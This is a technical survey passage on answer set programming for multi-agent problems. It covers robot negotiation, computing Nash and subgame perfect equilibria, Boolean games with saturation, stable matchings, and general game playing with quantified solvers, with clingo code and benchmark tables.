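In 2009, Son and others built a system that combined ASP planners with a Prolog program that passed messages between them. In 2019, Pianpak and others proposed a distributed ASP solver for path finding, which Son and colleagues describe as a preliminary implementation. Son and colleagues observed in 2022 that distributed planning had received little attention in ASP research.

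### Negotiation between agents with private information

A controller is no help if the agents refuse to share their plans. Son and colleagues describe how the two robots could negotiate without revealing where they are. First, r2 asks r1 to stay away from vertices 2, 3 and 4. Then r1 agrees to do so after two steps, on the condition that r2 later keeps clear of 2, 4 and 5. Each request is a logical formula, so a robot can test it by adding it to its own planning program. For r1, a request to keep clear from time 2 to time 4 becomes:

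```
:- at(r1,V,T), V = 2..4, T = 2..4.
```

If the program still has an answer set, r1 can accept. But r1 does not know that r2 is at vertex 4, so the obvious way to comply is to drive through vertex 4 to its target at vertex 5. r2 therefore adds the condition that r1 must not pass through vertex 4. This request nearly reveals r2's position, so negotiation only partly protects private information.

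The robots also have to agree on times. If r1 waits at vertex 1 until time 4, r2 can move to vertex 3 in the meantime, and r1 reaches its target at time 7. A planner with access to both positions would need only four steps.

Son and colleagues knew of only one prototype that interleaves negotiation with planning. It dates from 2009 and ran centrally on behalf of all the agents. Son and colleagues suggest that agents could exchange proposals using a formal ASP framework for negotiation that Son and others published in 2014. When the agents' goals conflict, an agent may gain by breaking an agreement. Ruling this out requires an equilibrium test, which a planning program does not contain.

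## Computing equilibria of games in which all players choose at once

To test for a pure Nash equilibrium, an encoding has to compare each player's action with that player's alternatives. This takes a few rules if the game is given as a small payoff table, but it takes a disjunctive program if the players' goals are logical formulas.

### Best replies as rules

The choice logic programs that De Vos and Vermeir introduced in 1999 turn a payoff table into a list of best replies. For every combination of actions by the other players, one rule lists the best actions for the remaining player, exactly one of which must hold. A further rule makes each player choose exactly one action. In clingo, the prisoner's dilemma looks like this, with c for cooperating and d for defecting:

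```
1 { row(c) ; row(d) } 1.
1 { col(c) ; col(d) } 1.
row(d) :- col(c).   row(d) :- col(d).
col(d) :- row(c).   col(d) :- row(d).
```

If two replies were equally good, the rule's head would be a choice between them, such as `1 { row(c) ; row(d) } 1 :- col(c).` Encoding two other games requires changing only the reply rules. In a coordination game, two robots meet in a corridor and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. In Matching Pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match; otherwise the column player wins.

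| Game | Row's best reply | Column's best reply | Answer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always defect | Always defect | 1: both defect |
| Coordination | Copy the other | Copy the other | 2: both left, both right |
| Matching Pennies | Copy the other | Do the opposite | 0 |

Matching Pennies has no answer set because every choice of action leads to a contradiction. If the column player shows heads, the row player must show heads, so the column player must also show tails, which breaks the rule that each player chooses only one action. *EGuaranteeNash for Boolean Games is NEXP-Hard* notes that the game has a mixed equilibrium in which each player wins half the time, but these rules cannot express it. Games without a pure equilibrium are common. According to *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025), the probability that a game with random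 payoffs has a pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as the number of actions available to each player grows.

Without the two choice rules at the top, the reply rules can only support each other, and every game has the empty set as its only answer set.

The ordinary "or" of a disjunctive program cannot replace these exclusive choices. Writing `row(h) ; row(t).` and `col(h) ; col(t).` for Matching Pennies adds an answer set in which both players show both sides of their coins, because the reply rules force all four atoms to be true and the "or" allows this.

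Working out the best replies by hand invites errors, so it is safer to give clingo the payoffs as facts. Here `pay(P,A,B,V)` means that player P receives V for playing A against B:

```
player(row).  player(col).  action(c).  action(d).
pay(P,c,c,3) :- player(P).  pay(P,c,d,0) :- player(P).
pay(P,d,c,5) :- player(P).  pay(P,d,d,1) :- player(P).

1 { play(P,A) : action(A) } 1 :- player(P).
:- play(P,A), play(Q,B), P != Q,
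   pay(P,A,B,V), pay(P,C,B,W), W > V.
```

The constraint discards a profile if player P would get a higher payoff by switching to some action C. If the programmer writes `W >= V` instead, C can be the action that P already plays, so every profile violates the constraint and the program finds no equilibrium in any game.

With 100 actions per player and no equal payoffs, the constraint has 990,000 ground instances, because it compares every pair of actions. Computing the best payoff against each action first reduces this to 19,800:

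```
best(P,B,M) :- player(P), action(B), M = #max { W : pay(P,_,B,W) }.
:- play(P,A), play(Q,B), P != Q,
   pay(P,A,B,V), best(P,B,M), V < M.
```

*Representing Pure Nash Equilibria in Argumentation* (2020) translates payoff tables into arguments that attack each other, partly to explain to people untrained in game theory why a profile is an equilibrium.

### Ordered disjunction

Another way to write preferences into a program is *ordered disjunction*, which Brewka introduced in *Logic Programming with Ordered Disjunction* (2002). A head A × B means A if possible and otherwise B, and the program ranks its answer sets by how well they satisfy such rules. Foo, Meyer and Brewka applied these programs to games in *LPOD Answer Sets and Nash Equilibria* (2004).

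Ordered disjunction suits games because a rule can list all of a player's actions from best to worst. In Matching Pennies, `row(h) × row(t) :- col(h)` means that the row player prefers heads to tails when the column player shows heads. If the program also makes each player choose one action, every profile is an answer set. The equilibria are the profiles in which every player plays the first action listed in the rule that applies to them.

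The highest-ranked answer set may not be an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, exactly one player makes a second-choice reply in each of the four profiles, so all four share the top rank although none is an equilibrium. The program can also miss an equilibrium when two actions have equal payoffs, because A × B always ranks one action above the other and an equally good reply can be treated as worse.

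Clingo has no × sign, but a minimisation statement has a similar effect. If the constraint in the payoff program is replaced with a rule that derives `unhappy(P)` when player P wants to switch, the statement `#minimize { 1,P : unhappy(P) }` finds the profiles with the fewest such players. These profiles are equilibria only if the minimum is 0, as it is for the prisoner's dilemma. For Matching Pennies, the minimum is 1.

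### Why payoff tables do not scale

The payoff table for a game with 20 players and two actions each has 20,971,520 entries, and with 30 players it has more than 32 billion. Listing best replies instead of payoffs hardly helps, since the 20-player game still needs up to 20 × 2¹⁹ = 10,485,760 rules.

If each player's payoff depends on only a few other players, using a separate table for each player avoids this growth. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) translates such games into formulas for a SAT solver. Some clauses make each player choose exactly one action, and others rule out any action that is not a best response. For 20 players with two actions each, whose payoffs depend on their own action and those of three others, the formula needs at most 360 clauses, and its size doubles if the number of players doubles.

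A solver can also avoid writing out the table. *Constraint games* express each player's preferences as constraints, and *A Complete Solver for Constraint Games* (2014) presents the first solver guaranteed to find all their pure equilibria. The solver discards actions that are never a best reply, such as cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, because no equilibrium can contain them. It outperformed Gambit, a widely used game theory package. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) still lists a search for pure equilibria among Gambit's functions.

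### Boolean games

In a Boolean game, where formulas replace payoffs, a profile is worth 1 to a player if it satisfies the player's goal and 0 otherwise. Because a player with many variables has too many strategies to list, De Clercq and colleagues proposed a disjunctive program in 2014 that tests all deviations at once. It has three parts:

1. Guess a profile and determine which players reach their goals.
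2. Guess a deviation for each player and determine which players would fail to reach their goals by switching to it.
3. Require that no deviation helps any player.

As an example, suppose that two robots share a charger that works only if exactly one of them plugs in. Each robot wants to be the one that charges. Robot 1's goal is "I plug in and robot 2 does not", and robot 2's goal is the reverse. In clingo's syntax, the program looks like this:

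```
% Part 1: a profile
agent(1..2).
act(I) ; -act(I) :- agent(I).
goal(1) :- act(1), -act(2).
goal(2) :- act(2), -act(1).

% Part 2: a deviation for each robot
dev(I) ; ndev(I) :- agent(I).
ngoal(1) :- ndev(1).   ngoal(1) :- act(2).
ngoal(2) :- ndev(2).   ngoal(2) :- act(1).

% Part 3: no deviation may help
pleased(I) :- goal(I).
pleased(I) :- ngoal(I).
sat :- pleased(1), pleased(2).
dev(I)   :- sat, agent(I).
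ndev(I)  :- sat, agent(I).
ngoal(I) :- sat, agent(I).
:- not sat.
```

The atom `act(1)` means that robot 1 plugs in, and `dev(1)` means that it plugs in under its deviation. The atom `ngoal(1)` means that robot 1 would miss its goal if it alone deviated, so the rules combine its deviation with robot 2's original action. A robot has no reason to deviate from the profile if it already reaches its goal or if it would still miss its goal after deviating.

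| Who plugs in | Goals reached | Helpful deviation | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | Either robot plugs in | no |
| Robot 1 | Robot 1's | None | **yes** |
| Robot 2 | Robot 2's | None | **yes** |
| Both | None | None | **yes** |

The last equilibrium is bad for both robots, but neither can do better by unplugging. Every answer set contains all the `dev` and `ndev` atoms, which have no meaning there, so `#show act/1.` is useful for displaying only the profile.

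### Why saturation works

The last part of the program uses *saturation*, which means that deriving `sat` also makes every atom about deviations true. The solver accepts a set M as an answer set only if no smaller subset of M satisfies the reduct. Because M contains both `dev(1)` and `ndev(1)`, a smaller subset can pick either one, and likewise for robot 2. The subset cannot change the profile, because M contains only one of `act(1)` and `-act(1)`. By looking for a smaller subset, the solver therefore searches through all the deviations from one fixed profile.

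If nobody plugs in, the solver can pick `dev(1)` and `ndev(2)`. No rule derives `ngoal(1)`, because robot 1 plugs in and robot 2 does not. Robot 1 is not pleased, `sat` does not follow, and the remaining atoms form a smaller model:

{-act(1), -act(2), dev(1), ndev(2), ngoal(2), pleased(2)}

The solver therefore rejects the profile. If only robot 1 plugs in, `goal(1)` holds, so robot 1 is pleased. The atom `act(1)` also implies `ngoal(2)`, so robot 2 is pleased whichever deviation the solver picks. `sat` therefore always follows and implies all the other atoms, so no smaller model exists.

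If the programmer forgets the constraint `:- not sat`, the program returns six answer sets instead of three. Each extra answer set consists of the profile in which nobody plugs in and a deviation that helps at least one robot. When debugging, a programmer can find out why a profile is not an equilibrium by fixing the profile, deleting the constraint and reading off the deviation.

Default negation is dangerous in the part about deviations. Suppose the programmer describes the ways in which robot 1 can fail by cases:

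```
ngoal(1) :- not dev(1).
ngoal(1) :- dev(1), act(2).
```

The conditions are correct, but the program now finds only one of the three equilibria, in which robot 1 charges. Saturation puts `dev(1)` into every candidate, so the reduct deletes the first rule. If robot 2 has plugged in, the solver can then pick the deviation in which robot 1 stays unplugged, where no rule derives `ngoal(1)`. The program wrongly counts this deviation as an improvement for robot 1. Writing `ndev(1)` instead of `not dev(1)` avoids the problem.

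The encoding is much smaller than a payoff table if the goals are short, but it loses this advantage if a goal can only be written as a huge formula. *Exact and Heuristic Methods for Solving Boolean Games* (De Clercq, Bauters and colleagues, 2017) gives an upper limit of (p + 5m + 1)n + 9 rules before grounding, where n is the number of agents, p the largest number of variables any agent controls, and m the largest number of "and" and "or" signs in a goal. A game with twenty agents, one variable per agent and up to ten such signs per goal needs at most 1,049 rules, while its payoff table has 20,971,520 entries.

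### Groups, waste, costs and forbidden actions

In a pure equilibrium, no player can gain by acting alone, but a group may still gain by acting together. In an example from De Clercq and colleagues, four students decide whether to join a project. Student 1 stays out unless all the others join, and student 4 wants to work alone or not at all. Student 2 wants to join with at least one partner, and student 3 wants to join with student 2 or 4. If nobody joins, no student can gain alone, so this is an equilibrium. But students 2 and 3 both gain if they join together, so the core excludes this equilibrium. The core contains just one profile, in which only students 2 and 3 join, and it satisfies all four students.

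To compute the core, the program also guesses a coalition. Players outside the coalition keep their actions, and the program derives `sat` if at least one member fails to gain. It must also derive `sat` for the empty coalition, which has no member who could fail to gain. Without this rule, the solver can always pick the empty coalition and avoid deriving `sat`, so the program rejects every profile of every game.

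*Pareto optimality* removes the equilibrium in which both robots plug in, which the core keeps because no deviation lets both of them charge. A profile is Pareto optimal if no other profile makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. This equilibrium fails because if robot 2 unplugs, robot 1 can charge and robot 2 loses nothing. To test for Pareto optimality, the program evaluates all the goals again under the joint deviation. It accepts the original profile if some player is strictly better off under the original profile than under the deviation, or if every player is at least as well off.

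Costs can also remove this equilibrium. In the extension that De Clercq and colleagues implemented, a player puts reaching its goal ahead of keeping its costs low. If plugging in costs 1, a robot that cannot charge prefers to unplug, so only the two equilibria in which one robot charges remain. The program adds up the costs one action at a time, and saturation produces every possible total, so the program can become large. An agent with ten variables that cost 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 has 1,024 possible totals. The rules that compare the old cost with the new one then have more than half a million ground instances each.

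A game may forbid some strategies, for example by letting a student join at most one project. An ordinary constraint can exclude forbidden profiles, but not forbidden deviations. Since saturation makes all deviation atoms true, a constraint such as `:- dev(a), dev(b)` would discard every answer set. Instead, the program derives `sat` from a forbidden deviation, so the deviation does not count against the profile.

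### How well the solver performed

De Clercq and colleagues tested their program in 2014 using the solver DLV. In their *project games*, each agent decides which projects to join. For each project, an agent may want to join, want to stay out or have no preference. Unless it wants to stay out, it may also insist that some or all of its preferred partners join, or that certain other agents do not. The researchers generated 100 games for each setting, with 5 to 50 agents and one to three projects, and allowed five minutes per game.

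They compared the program with De Vos and Vermeir's payoff-table encoding and with a stochastic heuristic called WSLpS ("win-stay, lose-probabilistic-shift"). The heuristic starts with random actions. In each round, an agent checks up to five agents whose goals depend on its actions. If all are satisfied, it keeps its actions. Otherwise, it flips each of its variables with a probability that rises from 1% if one of five is unsatisfied to 81% if all five are. The heuristic stops when it reaches an equilibrium.

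WSLpS was faster on small games, but the disjunctive program overtook it as the number of agents grew, and did so at fewer agents when there were more projects. In many of the larger settings, the disjunctive program solved every game while the other two methods consistently ran out of time. The payoff-table encoding did far worse than the disjunctive program, as expected from its size, since it can need about 9 × 10⁴⁵ rules with 50 agents and three projects.

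The disjunctive program also beat WSLpS at finding core elements in the harder games. A further test used two projects, a limit of one project per agent and random costs from 0 to 2, and allowed ten minutes per game. Core elements took longer to find than equilibria, and requiring Pareto optimality slowed only the search for equilibria. Neither rival method could handle this test, so the results show only that the program could solve medium-sized games.

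The 2017 study replaced DLV with clingo and WASP and added more methods for comparison, including random guessing and *tabu search*, in which players take turns switching to best replies and avoid the 20 most recent profiles.

| Games | Agents | Fastest at finding one equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals, 2 to 8 variables per agent | 5–100 | Random guessing |
| Project games with up to 5 projects | 5–50 | Tabu search |
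| Project games with up to 20 projects | 15–35 | Disjunctive ASP, once there were many variables |
| Harder games without cycles of influence | 5–50 | Random guessing, then a special algorithm for such games |

Random guessing did well because a random goal rarely depends on the agent's own variables, and when it doesn't, the agent cannot gain by switching strategies. Almost every profile is therefore an equilibrium. With 100 agents and eight variables each, the first guess was usually correct. The project games were harder. With 20 agents and five projects, half of the random searches ran out of time, and the others typically needed about 430,000 guesses. Tabu search slowed down with more projects because an agent with 20 projects may have to check over a million strategies to find a best reply.

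Random guessing often found equilibria in which no agent reached its goal. With 35 agents and 20 projects, 89% of its runs ended this way. An ASP program can instead maximize the number of agents that reach their goals. Adding `#maximize { 1,I : goal(I) }` to the charger program, for example, removes the equilibrium in which both robots plug in. ASP can also prove that a game has no equilibrium, while the heuristics would search until they ran out of time.

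Clingo and WASP took similar times to find equilibria. With costs and constraints, WASP tended to be faster at finding core elements, and clingo at finding Pareto-optimal core elements. The designers of the disjunctive program ran both studies on games they had generated, so the results are better evidence of how each method scales than of which is fastest on real problems.

De Clercq, Schockaert and colleagues (2018) extended Boolean games to agents with incomplete information. They proved that finding a profile that all agents consider a possible equilibrium is no harder, in terms of complexity classes, than finding an ordinary equilibrium.

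No comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to include an ASP solver for these games. Recent tests concentrate on mixed equilibria and numerical methods. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, for example, compares its method with the optimisation solver Gurobi and two specialised algorithms. It also finds that only one of its classes of test games consistently produced non-trivial equilibria, so overly easy benchmarks are not limited to Boolean games.

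### Quantifiers instead of saturation

Quantified ASP can state the equilibrium condition without saturation. For the charger game, the three parts are:

```
% There is an answer set of this program
agent(1..2).
{ act(I) } :- agent(I).

% such that all answer sets of this program
{ dev(I) } :- agent(I).

% satisfy this constraint.
gain(1) :- not act(1), dev(1), not act(2).
gain(2) :- not act(2), dev(2), not act(1).
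:- gain(I).
```

Default negation is safe here because the solver checks each deviation separately. CASPER, the counterexample-guided solver that Cuteri and colleagues extended in 2026, uses clingo to search both for profiles and for deviations that benefit a player. If it first tries the profile in which nobody plugs in, the counterexample "robot 1 plugs in" rules out every profile except the three equilibria, so the second profile it tries is an equilibrium.

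Weak constraints can also select the equilibrium with the lowest total penalty. Cuteri and colleagues tested CASPER on problems such as finding the best explanation for an observation and colouring graphs, but not on computing equilibria, so whether CASPER is faster than saturation for games is unclear. The quantified version is easier to write correctly, which makes it useful for checking a hand-written saturation program on small examples.

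### Stable matchings and coalitions

Some problems with several self-interested agents need no saturation because only pairs can deviate. In the *stable roommates problem*, each agent ranks all the others, and the program has to divide them into pairs. A matching is stable if no two agents prefer each other to their assigned roommates. With `prefers(X,Y,Z)` for "X prefers Y to Z", four rules are enough:

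```
1 { room(X,Y) : agent(Y), Y != X } 1 :- agent(X).
:- room(X,Y), not room(Y,X).
wants(X,Y) :- room(X,Z), prefers(X,Y,Z).
:- wants(X,Y), wants(Y,X), X < Y.
```

For 100 agents, the third rule has 485,100 ground instances and the last has at most 4,950. A single constraint that compared two agents and their roommates directly would have over 20 million.

A stable matching may not exist. Suppose that a prefers b to c, b prefers c to a, c prefers a to b, and all three rank d last. Whoever shares a room with d can find a partner who also wants to move. If a is with d, for example, a and c both prefer each other. Replacing the last constraint with a weak one finds a matching with the fewest such pairs, which is one in this case:

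```
:~ wants(X,Y), wants(Y,X), X < Y. [1,X,Y]
```

*A General Framework for Stable Roommates Problems using Answer Set Programming* (Erdem, Fidan and colleagues, 2020) covers many variants of this kind, most of them NP-hard, in one system, SRTI-ASP. *Finding Personalized Good-Enough Solutions to Unsatisfiable Stable Roommates Problems* (2025) continues the work on problems without a stable matching.

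In the related *stable marriage problem*, each pair consists of one agent from each of two groups. Different notions of the best stable matching usually require separate algorithms. De Clercq, Schockaert and De Cock (2015), in *Solving Stable Matching Problems using Answer Set Programming*, used one adaptable encoding instead. They believed it was the first exact method for several kinds of optimal matching when agents may rank others equally or refuse some partners. One kind minimises the dissatisfaction of the worst-off agent, and another treats the two groups as equally as possible. An earlier version, *Modeling Stable Matching Problems with Answer Set Programming* (2013), used saturation to compare each stable matching with all the others. In clingo, a minimisation statement is simpler, because the matchings only need to be ranked by a number.

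With larger groups, the problem is again as hard as it is for Boolean games. In a *hedonic game*, agents divide into coalitions, and each agent cares only about who is in its coalition. A division is in the core if no group would prefer to leave and form its own coalition. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015) proved that deciding whether such a division exists is Σ2P-complete, even when each agent just adds up how much it values the other members. It concludes that finding one with an ordinary NP solver is likely to take exponentially many calls to the solver.

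An encoding needs saturation or quantifiers to test every possible coalition, and 20 agents can form 1,048,575 of them. If the application limits coalitions to at most three members, only 1,350 remain, and a normal program can check each one with its own constraint.

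## Solving games played in turns

When players move one after another and see every earlier move, testing for an equilibrium also requires considering what they would do later in the game. Game theorists call this an extensive game with perfect information and represent it as a *game tree*. Each branch is a move, each path from the root is a *history*, and each complete path ends with a payoff for every player. A *strategy* specifies a player's move after every history where it is that player's turn, including histories that never occur if everyone follows their strategy.

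### Empty threats and subgame perfection

In *Logic Programming Agents and Game Theory*, De Vos and Vermeir use a game between a child and a parent. The child chooses to be good or bad. If the child is bad, the parent chooses whether to punish.

| Course of play | Child's payoff | Parent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 2 |
| Bad, punished | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, not punished | 2 | 1 |

The game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the child is bad and the parent does not punish. In the other, the child is good because the parent would punish bad behaviour. This threat is not credible, because punishing a child who has already been bad lowers the parent's payoff from 1 to 0. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* requires every player's strategy to be a best reply after every history, so the second equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

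In another of their examples, two people share two identical objects. Player 1 proposes a division, which player 2 accepts or rejects, and after a rejection neither gets anything. Player 1 has three strategies and player 2 has eight, since player 2 needs a reply to each proposal. In clingo, a short program finds the Nash equilibria among the 24 profiles:

```
offer(0..2).                      % objects for player 2
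1 { propose(K) : offer(K) } 1.
{ accept(K) } :- offer(K).
pay(K,2-K) :- accept(K).          % player 1's payoff
pay(K,0)   :- offer(K), not accept(K).
```

:- propose(K), pay(K,V), pay(L,W), W > V.
:- propose(K), K > 0, not accept(K).
```

| Player 1 offers | Offers that player 2 would accept | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 objects | 0,1,2 / 0,1 / 0,2 / 0 / 2 / none | 6 |
| 1 object | 1,2 / 1 | 2 |
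| 2 objects | 2 | 1 |

The last constraint tests player 2's reply only to the offer that player 1 makes. If the programmer replaces `propose(K)` with `offer(K)` in that line, player 2 must accept any offer of at least one object. Two equilibria remain, both subgame perfect. Player 2 either accepts every offer and gets nothing, or rejects only an offer of nothing and gets one object.

### Ordered choice logic programs

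De Vos and Vermeir's own encoding uses *ordered choice logic programs*, which they introduced in 2000 in *A logic for modeling decision making with dynamic preferences*. These extend their earlier choice logic programs by grouping the rules into components ranked from general to specific. When applicable rules support different alternatives of the same decision, the more specific rule *defeats* the more general one. If neither is more specific, either can defeat the other.

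To translate a game, they create one component for each payoff, with higher payoffs more specific, and put the decisions in the most specific component of all. Every move on every complete path then becomes the head of a rule. The rule goes into the component for the payoff that the moving player would receive at the end of that path. For the child and the parent, the result is as follows (in informal notation, with "or" for an exclusive choice and "spare" for not punishing):

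```
Decisions:   good or bad.      punish or spare.
Payoff 2:    bad :- spare.
Payoff 1:    good.             spare :- bad.
Payoff 0:    bad :- punish.    punish :- bad.
```

This version yields the Nash equilibria. If the child is good and the parent would punish, the rule `bad :- punish` applies, but `good` has a higher payoff and defeats it. Because the child is not bad, neither of the parent's rules applies, and nothing prevents the parent from choosing to punish.

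The translation for subgame perfect equilibria differs from the Nash translation only in its rule bodies, which refer just to later moves on the path instead of both earlier and later ones. The parent's rules therefore become `spare.` and `punish.`, with no condition on the child. The rule `spare.` now always applies and defeats `punish.`, so the child chooses to be bad. The child's rules stay the same because the child moves first. For the object-sharing game, the Nash translation gives nine stable models and the subgame perfect translation gives two.

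Some of these equilibria are fragile because a player is indifferent between two moves, as player 2 is when offered nothing. *Dynamic decision-making in logic programming and game theory* (De Vos and Vermeir, 2002) defines *cautious* Nash equilibria to exclude profiles that a player could rationally leave.

### One program per player

The single program mixes the players' rules. De Vos and Vermeir also give each player a separate program and connect the programs in a loop. The first agent proposes a model, and the next adapts it to its own rules and passes it on. The process stops when a model goes around the whole loop unchanged.

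With the subgame perfect rules, the child might begin with "good". The parent adds "spare", the child switches to "bad", and the parent changes nothing. With the Nash rules, the parent can answer "good" with either "punish" or "spare". "Punish" leaves the child good, and "spare" leads to the other equilibrium. De Vos and Vermeir report that the loop settles after at most as many rounds as there are agents, whatever the first proposal.

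De Vos, Crick and colleagues, in *A Multi-Agent Platform using Ordered Choice Logic Programming*, generalised the loop to networks of agents, which they call LAIMA systems. One-way channels carry atoms between agents, and a filter on each channel limits what the sender reveals. An agent ranks incoming information below its own rules. All agents start without input and recompute their answer sets until no agent's beliefs change. Starting without input prevents two agents from believing something only because each heard it from the other, much as answer sets exclude circular support within one program.

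The implementation uses JADE, a Java framework for agents, and a front end called OCT. For each ordered rule, OCT adds two atoms that record whether the rule is applied or defeated. It then passes the resulting ordinary program to smodels.

De Vos and colleagues illustrate the system with an agent that can rent or buy a computing cluster. If the agent rents, the supplier can provide full or reduced power. With full power, the agent can use the cluster once or many times.

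| Course of play | Agent's payoff | Supplier's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0 | 0 |
| Rent, reduced power | 2 | 1 |
| Rent, full power, many uses | 3 | 3 |
| Rent, full power, one use | 1 | 1 |

The system has two answer sets, which match the game's two Nash equilibria: "rent, many uses" with full power, and "rent, one use" with reduced power. Only the first is subgame perfect, since an agent with full power would not stop after one use.

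The agent in this game moves twice, which can cause an error in hand-written encodings. Suppose a single use at full power gave the agent a payoff of −1 instead of 1, and consider the profile "buy, one use" with full power. Switching only to renting lowers the agent's payoff from 0 to −1, and switching only to many uses leaves it at 0, but making both changes raises it to 3. A program that tests one changed move at a time would wrongly accept this profile as a Nash equilibrium. For subgame perfection in a finite game, testing single moves is enough if the program does so after every history.

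LAIMA's agents recompute everything, including the grounding, whenever new information arrives. If an agent has no answer set, communication stops at that agent and the others get no warning. De Vos and colleagues report no running times, so the platform is evidence that the design works on small games but not that it scales.

The translations also need the whole game tree. Tic-tac-toe can be played out in 255,168 ways, and writing one rule for each move in each of them gives about 2.1 million rules.

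### Listing positions instead of histories

Many histories lead to the same position. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can list them and work out from which ones player x can force a win:

```
win(S) :- won(x,S).
win(S) :- turn(x,S), move(S,S2), win(S2).
win(S) :- turn(o,S), win(S2) : move(S,S2).
```

Player x can win from a position if at least one move on x's turn, or every move on o's turn, leads to a position that x can still win. The atom `turn(o,S)` must hold only in unfinished positions. If it also held on a full board, where o has no moves, the condition in the last rule would be trivially true, and the program would count draws as wins for x.

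These rules need no guessing and are the simplest choice when the positions fit in memory. Connect-4 has about 4.5 trillion positions on its standard board, although its rules fit on a page. The encoding of such a game has to start from the game's rules.

### Single-player games described by rules

*General game playing* is the study of programs that receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and play it without human help. The rules are written in the Game Description Language (GDL), which uses the syntax of logic programs. Its keywords include `legal` for permitted moves, `does` for chosen moves, `true` for the current position, `next` for the next position, `terminal` for the end of the game, and `goal` for the score.

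Thielscher, in *Answer Set Programming for Single-Player Games in General Game Playing*, showed in 2009 how to turn these rules into an answer set program automatically. The translation adds a time argument to everything that can change, so `true(F)` becomes `holds(F,T)` and `next(F)` becomes `holds(F,T+1)`. A few more rules then search for a winning sequence of at most n moves. In current clingo syntax, they could look like this:

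```
time(1..n).
1 { does(x,M,T) : move_domain(M) } 1 :- time(T), not ended(T).
ended(T)   :- terminal(T).
ended(T+1) :- ended(T), time(T).
:- does(x,M,T), not legal(x,M,T).
:- not ended(n+1).
:- ended(T), not ended(T-1), not goal(x,100,T).
```

This is a planning program with the game's rules in place of action laws. To search from the middle of a game, the player replaces the facts about the initial position with facts about the current one.

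In Thielscher's example, eight single coins lie in a row, at places a to h. A move takes a single coin, jumps over exactly two coins and lands on another single coin to form a pair. The goal is to leave no single coins. Jumping from a to d and then from c to e leaves four single coins and no legal move. The solver finds a solution in four moves: d to g, f to b, c to a, and e to h.

Thielscher tested 14 games, mostly from past competitions, on a 1.66 GHz processor and compared the results with those of complete forward search in Fluxplayer, which was then the strongest general player on single-player games. The table shows a selection of the results.

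| Game | ASP (seconds) | Fluxplayer (seconds) | Moves in solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state space | 0.27 | 343.38 | 14 |
| Parallel asteroids | 0.72 | 97.19 | 10 |
| Eight puzzle | 77.11 | over 1,800 | 30 |
| Parallel blocks world | 9.78 | 1.80 | 3 |
| Peg jumping | over 1 GB of memory | 9.53 | 31 |

ASP was faster in nine games and Fluxplayer in four, and neither solved the remaining one. ASP failed in four games, each time because it reached the memory limit. Thielscher suggests that a player estimate the size of the ground program from the domains of the variables and start the ASP search only if the program is likely to fit in memory. *Centurio, a General Game Player* (Möller, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that also used ASP for single-player games and used random simulations (Monte Carlo tree search) for the rest.

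### Proving facts about a game

A general game player benefits from knowing, for example, that each square always has exactly one content. Random test games cannot prove such a property, because they may miss a counterexample. Schiffel and Thielscher used ASP to prove such properties by induction. One program checks that the initial position has the property. Another searches for a legal move from any position with the property to one without it. If neither program finds a violation, the property holds throughout the game.

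For the coin game, the second program consists of the game's rules, extended with time, and these lines:

```
1 { holds(cell(X,C),1) : content(C) } 1 :- place(X).
1 { does(player,M,1) : move_domain(M) } 1.
:- does(player,M,1), not legal(player,M,1).
bad :- place(X), not 1 { holds(cell(X,C),2) : content(C) } 1.
:- not bad.
```

It has no answer set, which proves the induction step without searching through whole games.

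An answer set would not necessarily disprove the property, because the position it starts from may be unreachable. For example, the coin game never leaves exactly one single coin. The induction step for this property fails, since a jump from a position with three single coins leaves one. The game never reaches such a position, because it starts with eight single coins and each jump removes two. The programmer can instead prove that the number of single coins is always even, which implies the original property.

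### Why an opponent requires alternating quantifiers

If the single-player program is applied to a two-player game, the solver chooses both sides' moves. As Thielscher notes, an answer set then represents a joint strategy for making one of the players win.

For example, suppose two players, x and o, take turns removing one or two sticks from a pile, and whoever takes the last stick wins. With three sticks, the program finds an answer set in which x takes one, o takes one and x takes the last. But o would take two and win. With four sticks, x can force a win by taking one, then taking two if o took one, or one if o took two. No conformant plan exists, because such a plan fixes all of x's moves in advance and x's second move has to depend on o's reply.

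Solving the game for x means determining whether x has a first move such that, for every reply by o, x has a second move that wins, and so on for longer games. Quantified ASP can express this the same way it expresses conditional planning, with the opponent's moves in place of observations.

Illegal moves need special care. If "for every" ranges over all possible moves, o can make an illegal one, the program then has no answer set, and the solver concludes that x cannot force a win. He, Saffidine and Thielscher (2024), in *Solving Two-player Games with QBF Solvers in General Game Playing*, avoid this in three steps:

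1. They number o's possible moves and represent the numbers in binary, so five moves need three true-or-false atoms.
2. The quantifier "for every" applies only to these atoms. If they represent a legal move, a rule forces o to make it.
3. If they represent an illegal move or an unused number, the solver may pick any legal move for o.

The third step gives x no unfair advantage, because other combinations of the atoms still test each of o's legal moves. The method then translates the program into a quantified Boolean formula (QBF).

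### How far the quantified solvers get

The way the formula is written greatly affects solving time. In Breakthrough, a game in which pawns race across the board, He and colleagues tested a 3 × 4 board with a limit of 19 moves. A preprocessor cut the formula from 29,957 variables to 1,072, and the solver CAQE's time from 150 seconds to 0.11. The order of the quantifiers also affects CAQE's speed. Atoms such as `legal` depend only on earlier moves, so the encoding can fix them before the solver considers the next move. With this order, CAQE took 19 seconds on a 4 × 4 board, but it timed out after 1,000 seconds when all such atoms came last. The order had much less effect on the speed of DepQBF, a solver that can often derive these values early by unit propagation.

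*Verification of General Games with QBF Solvers*, a later paper by He, Saffidine and Thielscher, compares CAQE with minimax search, which tries every move and reply. One version of minimax also stores the positions it has already evaluated. The times are in seconds and include preprocessing, and each run has a limit of 900 seconds.

| Game and board | Moves considered | CAQE | Minimax | Minimax with stored positions |
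|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4, 4 × 4 | 15 | 1.37 | 9.06 | 1.54 |
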